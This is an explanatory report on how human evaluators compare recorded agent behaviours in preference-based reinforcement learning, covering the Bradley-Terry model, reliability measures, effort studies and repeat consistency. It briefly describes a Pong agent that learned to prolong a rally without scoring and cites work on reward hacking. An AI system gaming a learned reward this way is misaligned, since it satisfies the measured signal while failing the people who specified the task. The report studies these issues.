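# How reliably people compare agent behaviours when no reward values are shown

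## What is the evaluator asked to do, and what is hidden?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number called the reward for each step it takes, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that turns behaviour into rewards. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead watches two recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program then uses hundreds or thousands of these picks to estimate a reward that would explain them. Papers call the person who picks a labeller, annotator, rater or teacher; this report uses *evaluator* for all of them. The evaluator sees the behaviour but no reward values. What the agent learns depends on how good the evaluator's picks are.

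For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) built a simulated scene in which a robot arm must pick up one of six cans from a table on the left and put it in one of four bins on a table on the right. They adapted the scene from the Can task in robomimic, a public set of robot-arm tasks and recordings that researchers still use. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026), for example, the arm moves a coke can from a large bin into a smaller one.

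A *state* here is a list of the positions and velocities of the arm's joints and of the objects at one instant. An *action* is the command the arm carries out next. A *trajectory* is the full recording of an attempt, made up of its states and the actions between them. The simulator records twenty states a second, so the longest attempt that Lyu and colleagues kept, which lasted eight seconds, has about 160 states. A *segment* is a continuous part of a trajectory, such as the thirty states in the second and a half when the gripper closes on the can and lifts it. The arm's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in any given state. Training changes the policy, which is normally a neural network.

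A reward function for this task assigns a number to every step. The simplest one gives 1 when the can lands in the bin and 0 otherwise.

### Why anyone would learn from comparisons

Under that simple reward, an arm that knocks over two other cans on the way earns the same 1 as an arm that touches nothing else. Lyu and colleagues interviewed twelve people who had just compared videos of the arm. The participants mentioned collisions, speed, path length, smoothness of movement and grip angle, and all twelve put either safety or efficiency first. To write a reward function that covers these concerns, someone would have to decide how many seconds one collision is worth, and make a similar decision for every other pair. Most people could not give those numbers, but they can still watch two attempts and say which they prefer.

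A person could instead show the robot what to do. This works for the can, and robomimic's recordings include many that people made by steering the arm remotely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that demonstration works less well for a machine with many joints and a body unlike ours. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) notes that a demonstrator has to know how to perform the task, whereas a judge only has to recognise a good outcome. It also notes that an agent that only imitates cannot get much better than the person it copies.

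The standard illustration is a backflip. Christiano and colleagues taught one to the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. It is unclear what formula would reward a backflip, but people know one when they see it. (The evaluators in this case were the researchers themselves, who knew exactly how the system would use their answers. *Preference Transformer* (2023), which collected human preferences on robomimic tasks, relied on its own researchers too.)

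An evaluator could in principle approve or disapprove of each step live, but the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone will watch. Researchers therefore fit a second neural network, the *reward model*, to the evaluator's answers and use it to score everything the evaluator doesn't watch. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

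### From two clips to a policy

Many later experiments copy the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, sometimes down to the wording of the instructions. It starts with a policy that behaves more or less at random, and the program cuts short clips from the resulting trajectories. The clips last 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and about 1.7 seconds in the Atari video games. The researchers chose these lengths by measuring how long people took to answer. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on; beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip at which that proportionality held.

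Next the program chooses which pairs to show. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent the evaluator those on which the three models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues drew clips at random. The choice affects any claim about reliability, because pairs selected for disagreement may well be harder to judge than random ones, in which case the evaluators' error rates are not directly comparable.

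The evaluator watches two clips and gives one of four answers: the left is better, the right is better, they are equally good, or it is impossible to tell. The contractors who did most of this work took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. A robot task required 700 answers and an Atari game 5,500, or between half an hour and about five hours of work per task.

The contractors received a sentence or two about each task. For the Hopper, the centre of the robot should move to the right, and if two clips are about even on that, the one with the higher centre is better. For the games, the contractors first played for five minutes. The general rule was to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to decide only on events visible in the clip. If one agent had more lives left or had reached a later level, the contractors were to ignore it. That last instruction is slightly unnatural, since a viewer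 who sees a spaceship in trouble tends to wonder how it got there, but the mathematics below depends on it.

Researchers usually discard "cannot tell" answers and keep ties. The pairs that people found incomprehensible therefore never enter the data, and every figure for label reliability describes only the pairs people were willing to judge. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) showed each pair to fifty people and lost up to 27 of 200 pairs in a round because "cannot tell" was the majority answer. The Atari contractors were told to use that button as little as possible, which presumably moved some confusion into the other three answers. Some designs give people no way to express doubt. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the task as a binary choice between two behaviours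 under "implicitly defined criteria".

### The formula that turns answers into rewards

Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how a person's answer depends on reward. Let $R_1$ be the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to the steps of the first clip, and $R_2$ the same sum for the second. The assumption is that the person prefers the first clip with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

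This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Suppose the rewards sum to 3 in the clip of a clean grasp and to 2 in the clip of a fumbled one. Then $e^3$ is about 20.1, $e^2$ is about 7.4, and the probability that the person prefers the clean grasp is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the sums. The probability is one half when the sums are equal and about 0.95 when they differ by 3. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap in Elo points between two players giving the chance that one beats the other.

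The model therefore allows for some human inconsistency. Under it, people should often disagree when two clips are close and almost always agree when they are far apart, though Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, whatever the clips show.

The program now adjusts the reward model so that the answers people actually gave become as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is

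$$-\big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

where $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is the label: (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second, (½, ½) for a tie. In the example, an evaluator who picks the clean grasp produces a loss of 0.31. An evaluator who picks the fumble produces 1.31, and the program responds by raising the rewards along the fumbled clip and lowering those along the clean one. A tie pulls the two sums towards each other. Nothing in this arithmetic can tell a slip of the finger from a considered opinion.

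The label also covers the clip as a whole, while the reward model has to give a number to each step. A sum of 3 could mean 0.1 for each of thirty frames, or 3 for the frame where the fingers close and 0 for the rest. Both fit the evaluator's answer equally well. Taranovic and colleagues treat this as a central weakness of existing methods, because the policy trains on the step-by-step numbers, which the labels don't determine. Narrowing those numbers down takes many overlapping comparisons, and each comparison carries little information. Ibarz and colleagues put the yield at a few hundred bits per hour for each evaluator.

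After that, the agent is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output in place of a programmed reward. The improved policy produces new trajectories, the evaluator gets new clips, and the cycle continues. The evaluator had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The evaluator's task therefore changes during training, from comparing clips of flailing to comparing two fairly competent attempts that differ in some detail.

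The same method applies to language models, where the two items are usually written answers to the same prompt. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents the Bradley-Terry model and pairwise preference data as standard parts of training these models with human feedback.

### What "no access to rewards" can mean

In all these experiments, the learning algorithm receives labels but never the true reward. The evaluator's position varies, and "hidden" or "unobserved" rewards can mean quite different things in different papers.

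Sometimes the reward is *absent*, meaning that no numerical reward exists that could settle which clip is better. The backflip is one example. The robot arm of Lyu and colleagues is a less direct one. All 636 trajectories in their collection were successful, so a reward for getting the can into the bin would be the same for every clip, and the evaluators had to work out their own criteria. Such experiments can show whether people are consistent and whether they agree with each other, but not whether they are right, because the only standard is what people want.

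In other experiments the reward is *undisclosed*. A scoring rule exists and the researchers use it to check results, but the evaluator gets only a description of the goal in words. Examples include the standard robot and Atari tasks of Christiano and colleagues, the Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues, and the study by Metcalf and colleagues, in which crowds judged a simulated two-legged walker that was supposed to stand, walk or run. Such tasks also allow a *synthetic labeller*, a program that answers each query by adding up the true reward in each clip and choosing the clip with the larger sum. Researchers rely heavily on synthetic labellers because they are fast and free.

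How much the evaluator knows depends on the task description. "The centre should move to the right" reveals most of the Hopper's reward function. Christiano and colleagues also removed the original robot tasks' penalties for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, because torques do not show in a video. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score so that the learner could not read the reward off the screen. Choices like these make human labels look closer to the true reward than they would be for an arbitrary scoring rule.

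Finally, researchers can *teach* people the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, had people learn a small delivery game on a grid. A move over white road costs one dollar, a move over brick costs two, a coin adds one, reaching the destination earns fifty and hitting a sheep loses fifty. People played several rounds until they knew the rules, and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short routes with no totals on the screen. The control groups in Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, worked under the same conditions, while other groups saw a total for each route. An evaluator who has been taught the reward and still prefers a route worth −5 to one worth −2 is unlikely to be doing so because they don't know the rules. They either misjudged the sum or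 were judging something else, such as how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best available, which Knox and colleagues call regret. Teaching the reward does make the task artificial. Both studies dropped people who showed poor understanding or attention, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that evaluators in real use don't have the true reward function to consult.

Human comparisons are useful when a task has no reward function, because anyone who already has one can train on it directly. But the accuracy of those comparisons can be measured only when a reward function exists and is either hidden from the evaluators or taught to them. Any claim about how accurate people are on tasks like the backflip is therefore an extrapolation from tasks that did not need human comparisons.

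### Three yardsticks of reliability

*Repeat consistency* is the share of repeated pairs on which an evaluator gives the same answer both times. Lyu and colleagues slipped ten repeats into a session of 115 pairs, so each inconsistent answer lowers a person's score by ten percentage points. Someone who chose left or right at random would still score about 50%.

*Inter-annotator agreement* is how often different evaluators give the same answer on the same pair. Because evaluators sometimes agree by chance, many studies correct for it. Fleiss' kappa, which Metcalf and colleagues use, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. If two answers are equally common and pairs of people agree 75% of the time, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5. Uncorrected figures need care because chance agreement depends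 on how many annotators must match. *AlignDiff* (2023) counted a pair as agreed only if all three annotators gave the same answer. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree a quarter of the time, while two would agree half the time.

*Label match* is the share of human labels that equal the labels computed from the hidden reward. It is the closest of these measures to accuracy, but it depends on whether the human label comes from one person or a group. Metcalf and colleagues compare the synthetic label with the majority vote of their fifty people. If each of the fifty picked the truly better clip only 60% of the time, independently of the rest, the majority would still pick it on about 90% of pairs, so a crowd can have a high label match even when its members' individual judgement is rather poor.

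An evaluator can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose the hidden reward for the robot arm is speed, and evaluators compare ten pairs of videos. In three pairs, the gentler attempt is also the faster one, and in the other seven it is slower. Ana and Ben always choose the gentler attempt. Carl tries to choose the faster one, but his attention wanders and he has a one in five chance of choosing wrongly each time he views a pair. On average, they would score as follows.

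| Evaluator | Repeat consistency | Agreement with Ana | Label match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | – | 30% |
| Ben | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Carl | 68% | 38% | 80% |

Carl's 68% is the chance of two correct answers (0.8 × 0.8) plus the chance of making the same mistake twice (0.2 × 0.2). A project that screened its evaluators by repeat consistency, or by agreement with the majority, would keep Ana and Ben and drop Carl. The reward model would then learn to reward moving cans gently, even though the hidden reward was for moving them fast.

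Ana made a mistake if her instructions mentioned speed. If they only asked which attempt was better, she answered the question, and the low label match reflects a difference between her goal and the researchers'. Ibarz and colleagues list mislabelling and mismatched goals as separate sources of error. They found mismatched goals in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the human evaluator penalised the character's death but the game's score does not.

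Label match cannot be measured when there is no reward. *AlignDiff* includes both cases. The physics engine supplied true values for a simulated walker's speed and height, so the annotators could be checked against them. How human the walk looked had no true value, so the only measure was agreement among the three annotators, which was lower for that attribute.

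## Is comparing two behaviours easier than other ways of giving feedback?

Researchers often justify using comparisons by saying that they take little effort. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, write that preference feedback "places low cognitive demands on the human". They add that it needs little training and tends to vary less than numerical scoring, because people don't have to set an absolute scale. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks, though they report this as an observation from their own work, not an experimental result.

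People could well be more consistent when they compare clips than when they score them, and still find comparing harder work. Someone who scores clips out of ten has to remember what a six meant an hour ago, and a comparison removes that problem. But the evaluator then has to watch two recordings instead of one.

### How to measure effort

Cognitive load is the portion of a person's working memory that a task takes up. Experimenters can't measure it directly, so they estimate it. In one method, people also do a simple second task, such as pressing a key when a light changes, and experimenters time their reactions. The slower they react, the more the main task is presumably occupying them. On the Paas scale, people rate their mental effort from one to nine. NASA-TLX (the Task Load Index) is a longer questionnaire with separate items for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort,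 frustration and how well people think they did.

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) measured the reaction times of 144 online workers, their mental effort on the Paas scale and their frustration on the NASA-TLX item. Half of the workers gave feedback on a simulated lunar lander that has to land upright between two flag posts, and the other half on one-word captions for photographs. Everyone gave feedback in four ways, with five questions for each, and the researchers varied the order so that practice and tiredness would not favour any of them. At the end, participants ranked the four ways.

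| Feedback | Lander task | Rank | Caption task | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Fly the lander from the keyboard | 1 | Type a caption | 3 |
| Thumbs up or down | Judge one video | 3 | Judge one caption | 1 |
| Pairwise choice | Pick the better of two videos | 2 | Pick the better of two captions | 2 |
| Marking parts | Select the best stretch of a video | 4 | Select the parts of the image that justify a caption | 4 |

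In the lander task, participants rated pairwise choice as more effortful than thumbs up or down, took longer over it and were less confident in their answers. They were also slower and less confident with pairwise choice than when flying the lander themselves, but their effort ratings for the two did not differ significantly. Marking the best stretch of a video was far more taxing than the other three methods. Participants found it the hardest, most frustrating and most needlessly complex, and it took them the longest.

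Comparing two videos therefore takes more effort than giving a simple verdict on one. Much of the extra effort in the lander task probably came from watching and remembering a second video, rather than from choosing between them. In the caption task, where comparing meant reading only one extra word, participants found pairwise choice neither significantly harder nor significantly slower than thumbs up or down. However, confidence was lower for pairwise choice in both tasks, so extra viewing can't fully explain the difference between the two methods.

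The lander participants still ranked pairwise choice above thumbs up or down, which they had rated as easier. People evidently care about more than effort when they give feedback.

### When reaction times and ratings don't match

The reaction times did not match the difficulty ratings. While they worked, participants pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. In the lander task, they reacted significantly more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs up or down. No other difference was significant, including those between pairwise choice and the other methods. In the caption task, participants reacted fastest while marking parts of the image, the kind of feedback they had rated as hardest.

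Koppol and colleagues suggest that unknown factors may affect how much effort people feel they are making. They also point out that people spent longer on the demanding tasks, which gave them more chances to respond to the circle and may have influenced the reaction times. The two methods may also measure different things. Reaction time reflects how busy someone is at a given moment, while a rating given afterwards may also reflect how long the task lasted and how unsure they felt. The two could therefore differ on a task that is slow and unpleasant but doesn't keep people very busy.

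The claim that comparisons have "low cognitive load" therefore means little without the measure used. Marking image regions was the least demanding of the four tasks by reaction time but the most demanding by ratings. Ratings and time taken are probably the better guide for someone planning to collect thousands of labels, since they relate to whether people will keep going. None of these measures shows how good the answers are.

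The experiment has other limits. Five questions are too few to tire anyone, whereas Lyu and colleagues, who also asked people how mentally challenging their comparisons were, ran sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. The lander videos were an even mix of successes and failures made by hand, and it is easy to give a crash a thumbs down. The study also had no numerical scores, so it doesn't test Christiano and colleagues' observation about them.

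### Longer sessions and other alternatives

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a longer test on simulated robots. Twenty people spent 30 minutes calling single clips good or bad and another 30 minutes choosing between pairs, in random order, with clips of one to two seconds. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 preferences, so a preference took 62% more time. For the Cheetah, a running robot, it took more than twice as long, mainly because many pairs looked very similar. Participants found comparing more demanding and more discouraging than rating, yet they liked the two equally. (One preferred comparing because it was more of a challenge.)

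People who compared clips got through about 17 a minute, two per comparison, while people who rated them got through about 14. Once the robot runs well, ratings carry little information because nearly every clip is rated good, but a comparison can still separate a good run from a slightly better one. White and colleagues accept that ratings may produce a less refined reward and suggest starting with ratings and finishing with comparisons. Given equal human time, though, the agents that learned from ratings did about as well as those that learned from comparisons, or better.

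Finer rating scales bring back the difficulty that comparisons avoid. One of the researchers tried scales with two to eight grades on the Cheetah, and the robot learned better with three to seven grades than with two or eight. The researchers attributed the drop at eight to the difficulty of rating accurately and consistently on such a fine scale. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person and three runs per scale, but it fits what Christiano and colleagues noticed about scores.

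The number of comparisons can matter more than the effort of each one. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. A questionnaire took them about four minutes, and free comments in speech or writing took about six. A full set of pairwise comparisons would have needed 153 answers, but participants had given only about 41, or one every 44 seconds, when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. Participants rated the comparisons as more burdensome than free comments on every part of NASA-TLX. One person gave comments straight after the comparisons, and their lingering tiredness affected their ratings of the comments.

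The study put comparisons at a disadvantage, because the researchers set out to show every pair instead of choosing informative ones. The questionnaire was quick partly because Shankar and colleagues already knew which three things to ask about, and nobody has a list like that for a backflip.

Comparing behaviours takes less physical effort than correcting a robot by hand. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared twelve people who answered preference questions about a robot carrying coffee with twelve from an earlier study who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. On NASA-TLX, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the preference group and 31.7 for the correction group. Overall workload averaged 17.4 and 24.2, which was not a significant difference, and the scores were closer without the physical item, at 20.1 and 22.7. The study detected only a physical saving, but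 groups of twelve could easily miss a moderate difference in mental effort.

Part of the strain of comparing seems to come from weighing several criteria at once. In the same study, participants had to balance four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay near the table, and avoid both the laptop and the person. When the robot told them which objective it was unsure about, they rated the workload as lower and the questions as easier. However, some participants missed being able to weigh the objectives against each other, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named objective over the rest.

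*Tell me why* (2024) acknowledges that explaining a choice takes more mental effort than just stating a preference. In its method, evaluators choose between trajectories and also mark the better and worse parts of each. The paper argues that people do less work in total because the agent learns faster. However, its experiments used a synthetic labeller, which cannot get tired or frustrated, and the lander results give reason to doubt that people would be as willing to do the extra marking.

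Showing more than two behaviours at a time looks more promising. In the user study for *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts spent 21 minutes using an interface for comparing groups of behaviours and 21 minutes comparing ordinary pairs. They gave 86.7% more preferences on average with groups, and their error rate was slightly lower (10.8% against 12.8%). Some of the effort of pairwise comparison therefore comes from the format, because an evaluator who judges isolated pairs has to start afresh each time.

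### How much behaviour to show

If watching is a large part of the work, the length of the recording should matter a lot. When Christiano and colleagues trained on single frames instead of clips in the robot tasks, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the results. A synthetic labeller gave the answers in that test, so the shortfall came from how little a frame contains, not from human confusion. With human evaluators, they found longer clips significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame.

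Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator needs two seconds to get oriented, plus 1.5 seconds for every second of video. A 0.1-second clip then takes 2.15 seconds to judge, a 1.5-second clip takes 4.25 seconds, and a one-minute clip takes 92 seconds, so an hour of work yields about 1,670, 850 or 39 answers respectively. Lengthening the clip from 0.1 to 1.5 seconds halves the number of answers, but each answer covers fifteen times as much behaviour. Lengthening it from 1.5 seconds to a minute makes each answer cover forty times as much behaviour, but leaves fewer than a twentieth as many answers, and each is still only "left", "right" or "equal".

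Christiano and colleagues reported collecting about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people judged whole trajectories, using less than ten times the human time. Each comparison therefore took less than a tenth as long. But whole trajectories can also be quick to judge. Bewley and Lecue used them in four small tasks, including a pendulum and a maze, and estimated that 600 to 620 labels took about an hour of human time. That is about six seconds per label, slightly less than participants in White and colleagues' study needed for a pair of very short clips.

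Clips can also be too short to understand. Christiano and colleagues often found longer clips easier to compare in the Atari games because they gave more context. In Qbert, their agent never learned to beat the first level from human labels, and they suspected that short clips of that game were confusing.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, put part of this trade-off into mathematics. They assume that an evaluator judges a segment σ of $L$ steps by the quantity

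$$R(\sigma) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat{Q}$$

Here $R(\sigma)$ is the reward collected before the last step, and $\hat{Q}$ is the evaluator's guess at what the agent will collect from the last step onwards. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Any error in the evaluator's guess is multiplied by $\gamma^{L-1}$, so it shrinks as the segment gets longer. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the error counts in full for a one-step segment, at 61% for fifty steps and at 14% for two hundred. But the same recordings yield fewer segments when each is longer, which makes the algorithm's estimates noisier. The best length is therefore somewhere in between, and a small experiment by Assmus and colleagues supported this.

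Their formula doesn't account for human effort, since it assumes that the evaluator takes in the whole segment perfectly, whether it lasts five steps or five thousand. Knox and colleagues also leave this out. They varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps with synthetic labels and found that longer segments improved learning in some settings but not in others. Experiments like these can show how much information a label carries, but not how long a segment can be before a person starts to forget the beginning of the first video.

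Longer recordings also make it harder to tell which moment led to a preference, because a single label covers more steps. In Bewley and Lecue's maze task, the agent was supposed to reach food near the top. Most recorded trajectories that entered the top third went on to the food, so the labels could not separate the value of reaching that area from the value of reaching the food. The algorithm gave high reward to the entire top third, and the agent learned to go there but had no reason to continue to the food. In another task, a small car usually reached its goal by driving straight ahead, and the learned reward penalised leaving that straight corridor. Recording length was not the only cause, because the car learned well from synthetic labels on the same recordings. People had also ranked the four tasks by how hard they were to judge, and that ranking predicted where learning from their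 labels would succeed.

Whole trajectories still have an advantage, because nobody has to guess what happens after the recording stops. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, chose them partly for this reason, while accepting that they make it harder to trace a preference to particular steps. They suspect that this difficulty caused the noise in their results. Their labels were simulated. One of their tasks, controlling a diabetic patient's insulin, runs for 5,760 steps, and a person could compare two records that long only by judging a summary or graph of them.

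Most of the evidence on the human side of the trade-off still comes from Christiano and colleagues (2017), who described how answering time grew with clip length but did not publish the measurements. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) proposes letting evaluators choose the clip length and change it during training. That seems sensible, because a second and a half is long enough for judging a hopping robot but apparently not for judging Qbert.

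## Does the same person give the same answer twice?

When Lyu and colleagues showed people a pair of robot-arm videos a second time, people repeated their first answer 79% of the time. The figure was 89% with an interface designed to help them.

The design came from the twelve interviews. Each person had compared 36 pairs of videos, in about 15 minutes on average, then watched a recording of their screen and explained what they had been thinking. Many had started judging before they knew what the arm could do. One man thought it essential that the arm not knock a can over, because it probably couldn't grab the can afterwards. After he saw the arm push a can down and pick it up, he changed how much collisions mattered to him. Others couldn't say whether a path was long because they didn't know how long paths usually were.

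People also missed things. One participant overlooked a slight bump between the can and the table, and nobody could tell from the video how hard the gripper pressed. They got bored too, with one calling the work "incredibly tedious" and many asking repeatedly how many pairs were left.

### What the redesigned interface changed

The new interface keeps the two videos side by side and adds buttons that jump to moments such as a collision, the pick-up or the can's highest point. A chart shows how each attempt compares with the whole collection on its most unusual feature, such as path length. The program also groups the attempts by similarity and begins with pairs that cover different groups, so evaluators see the range of behaviour early. After every repeated pair, evaluators see praise if their answers matched or a suggestion to take a break if they didn't.

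Lyu and colleagues gave this interface to 21 people and a plain one to another 21. Each person judged 105 different pairs drawn from 30 trajectories, plus ten repeats. The first repeat came after 15 pairs, and another followed every ten pairs after that.

| Average per person | Plain | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeats | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Mental challenge (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
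| Confidence in own labels (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| "The process is boring" (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, but those in mental challenge and confidence were not. People took about 16 seconds per pair with the redesigned interface, instead of 12.

People were given all the aids together, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. People might also have become more consistent with the plain interface if they had been made to spend four more seconds on each pair. They may have realised from the feedback messages that the program was checking their answers to repeated pairs. The charts also highlighted the same feature when a pair was repeated, so an evaluator who simply followed the highlight would give the same answer twice.

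The choice of repeats may also have favoured the redesigned interface. The program drew each one at random from the pairs the person had already judged, so early pairs were more likely to be repeated. On average, about three and a half of the ten repeats would come from the first 15 pairs. In the redesigned version, the early pairs were deliberately varied and therefore probably easier to judge. Some people may also have remembered their earlier answers, since the session lasted two hours at most.

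Lyu and colleagues suggest that evaluators are overconfident, which is plausible, but their evidence is weak. They point out that the group with the plain interface was less consistent but not significantly less confident, and that many of its 21 members later admitted to ignoring features that might matter (7 ignored speed and 14 ignored contact force). However, that group was less confident on average, and a comparison between groups of 21 could easily miss a real difference. A confidence rating of 4.81 out of 7 also can't be called too high or too low for someone who repeats 79% of their answers, because the two scales have no common unit. A better test would ask people how many of their answers they expect to repeat. The ignored features are weak evidence too, because contact force was invisible and someone who doesn't care about speed has no reason to track it.

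### From repeats to errors

A repeat consistency of 79% doesn't mean that 21% of answers are wrong. If an evaluator answers "left" once and "right" once, only one of the two answers can be a slip. Suppose the evaluator has a definite preference on every pair, and each answer departs from it with probability $e$, independently of all the others. As in the earlier example of Carl, the repeat consistency $c$ is then

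$$c = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

A consistency of 0.79 implies an error rate of about 12%, and 0.89 implies about 6%, so by this estimate the redesigned interface halved the error rate.

The formula does not account for "equal", which was a possible answer in the experiment. Someone who answers "equal" and later "left" has changed their answer without reversing a preference. The formula also assumes that the two answers are independent, but people who remember their first answer will repeat it, including any mistakes, and the true error rate is then higher than the formula gives. Repeating a comparison also cannot reveal an error if the evaluator overlooks the same collision both times.

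The formula also uses one error rate for all pairs. *Noise in Cognition*, a review of randomness in human judgement, distinguishes general lapses, such as pressing an unintended button, from noise in a person's estimate of each option. Noise in the estimates causes more reversals when the options are close. Suppose an evaluator always gives the same answer on 58% of pairs and picks at random on the other 42%. The repeat consistency is again 79% (0.58 + 0.21), but the average flip rate is 21% instead of 12%. This evaluator could still be more useful than one with a 12% flip rate on every pair, since random answers on near-ties do less harm than errors on clear cases.

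The Bradley-Terry model itself predicts some inconsistency. In the earlier example of a clean and a fumbled grasp, the model gave a 0.73 chance of preferring the clean one. An evaluator who chose with exactly that probability each time would repeat their answer on such a pair only 61% of the time.

Ten repeats are also too few to measure one person's consistency precisely. Someone whose true consistency is 79% has about a one in seven chance of scoring 60% or lower, so a project that dismissed people for such a score would lose many ordinary evaluators. People do differ in how consistent they are. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* found that people with more working memory chose more consistently between lotteries, although the correlations were only about 0.2.

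### Repeats in other tasks

The closest comparison is *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), in which 31 people watched simulations of a small wheeled robot driving past a bystander to reach a goal. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs of routes three times, once in a virtual-reality headset, once in a video from above and once in a video from the bystander's position. They saw the two routes one after the other, couldn't replay them and had to pick one.

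People changed their answers on almost a third of pairs between any two of these views. The view itself caused some of these changes, since people whose answers changed tended to prefer shorter, more direct routes on the flat screen and, in the headset, routes that kept further from the bystander. Ordinary inconsistency probably caused a large part of the changes, because answers from the two kinds of flat video matched each other no better than they matched answers from the headset. But nobody saw a pair twice in the same view, so the experiment did not measure how often people change their answers when the view stays the same.

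In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between two chatbot answers to their own questions and repeated the task three days later, on 75 comparisons in all. The researchers counted a match when the person preferred the same answer both times, however strongly. People matched their first choice in 74% of the comparisons where they had called it "much better", but in only 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance, though the Bradley-Terry model predicts a gap in this direction.

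| Study | What changed between showings | Same answer | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, plain interface | Nothing; same session | 79% | 12% |
| Lyu and colleagues, redesigned interface | Nothing; same session | 89% | 6% |
| de Heuvel and colleagues | The view; same session | 67–69% | 19–21% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Three days passed | 68% | 20% |

The two lower results came from studies that changed the view or waited three days before repeating the question. This fits the suspicion that repeats within a session make evaluators look more consistent than they are, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to prove it. In the text study, people read two answers to their own question, which is very unlike watching a robot, and the pairs had been selected to differ substantially.

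*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) also used unmarked repeats. Ten people looked at pictures of everyday scenes and chose one or more of five written descriptions of what a robot should do. They judged 20 of the 1,800 scenes twice. Because they saw pictures rather than clips of behaviour, they could not misperceive motion or forget a first clip. Consistency was the share of actions that a person either selected both times or left out both times. This measure is lenient, because someone who changes their mind completely, picking only the first action one time and only the second the next, still scores 60% for leaving out the other three. Zhang and colleagues weight people by these scores, so those with steadier answers count for more in the benchmark's overall results.

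### Circular preferences

A person who prefers attempt A to B, B to C and C to A has a circular, or intransitive, preference. No reward model can fit all three answers, because A's total reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's.

Shankar and colleagues write that human preferences are "frequently intransitive". Their example is a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it might startle them. These preferences need not be circular, because the user could rank a slow silent robot first, then a fast talkative one, then a slow talkative one, and the fast silent one last. A reward that scored speed and silence separately and added the scores would get this ranking wrong, but a neural network can learn that the combination is bad.

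Random slips also produce circles. Suppose the evaluator truly ranks A above B above C and flips each answer with probability $e$. The answers form a circle if only the answer on A and C flips, or if the other two flip and that one doesn't. The total probability is

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

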